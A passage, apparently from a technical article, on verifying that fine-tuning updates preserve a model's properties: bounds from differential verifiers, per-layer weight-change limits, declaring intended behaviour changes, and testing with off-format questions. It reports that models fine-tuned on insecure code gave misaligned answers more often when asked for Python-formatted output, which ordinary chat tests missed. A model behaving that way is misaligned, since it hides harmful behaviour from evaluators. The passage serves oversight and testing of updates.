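A differential verifier already computes lower and upper bounds on the difference, so it can check this requirement with the lower bound alone.

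Developers can also preserve a property while letting individual answers change, as Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues do with their limit on average error. This gives the model more freedom to learn, but it also allows an update to replace old mistakes with new ones. With a limit of 10 per cent, the updated model could get a completely different tenth of the inputs wrong than the original model did.

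Shang and colleagues instead specify a separate limit on weight changes for each block of the network. For example, a policy might freeze the early layers and allow changes of rank 8 in the others. The verifier sets this policy, so the company doing the fine-tuning can't choose its own limits.

Developers can rarely divide a language model's inputs so neatly, but before training they can write down which behaviours should change and by how much. For example, an update to improve medical advice might be allowed to change answers about doses, but not to lower the model's refusal rate for dangerous requests by more than one percentage point. Without such a declaration, a developer can claim that any difference a tester finds was intended.

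Tests for unintended changes should include unrelated questions in the same format as the training data. Betley and colleagues found that asking for answers formatted as Python code raised the rate of misaligned answers in all their models trained on insecure code. Some of these models had shown no such effect with the questions' original wording, so a comparison using only ordinary chat questions would have missed the change.
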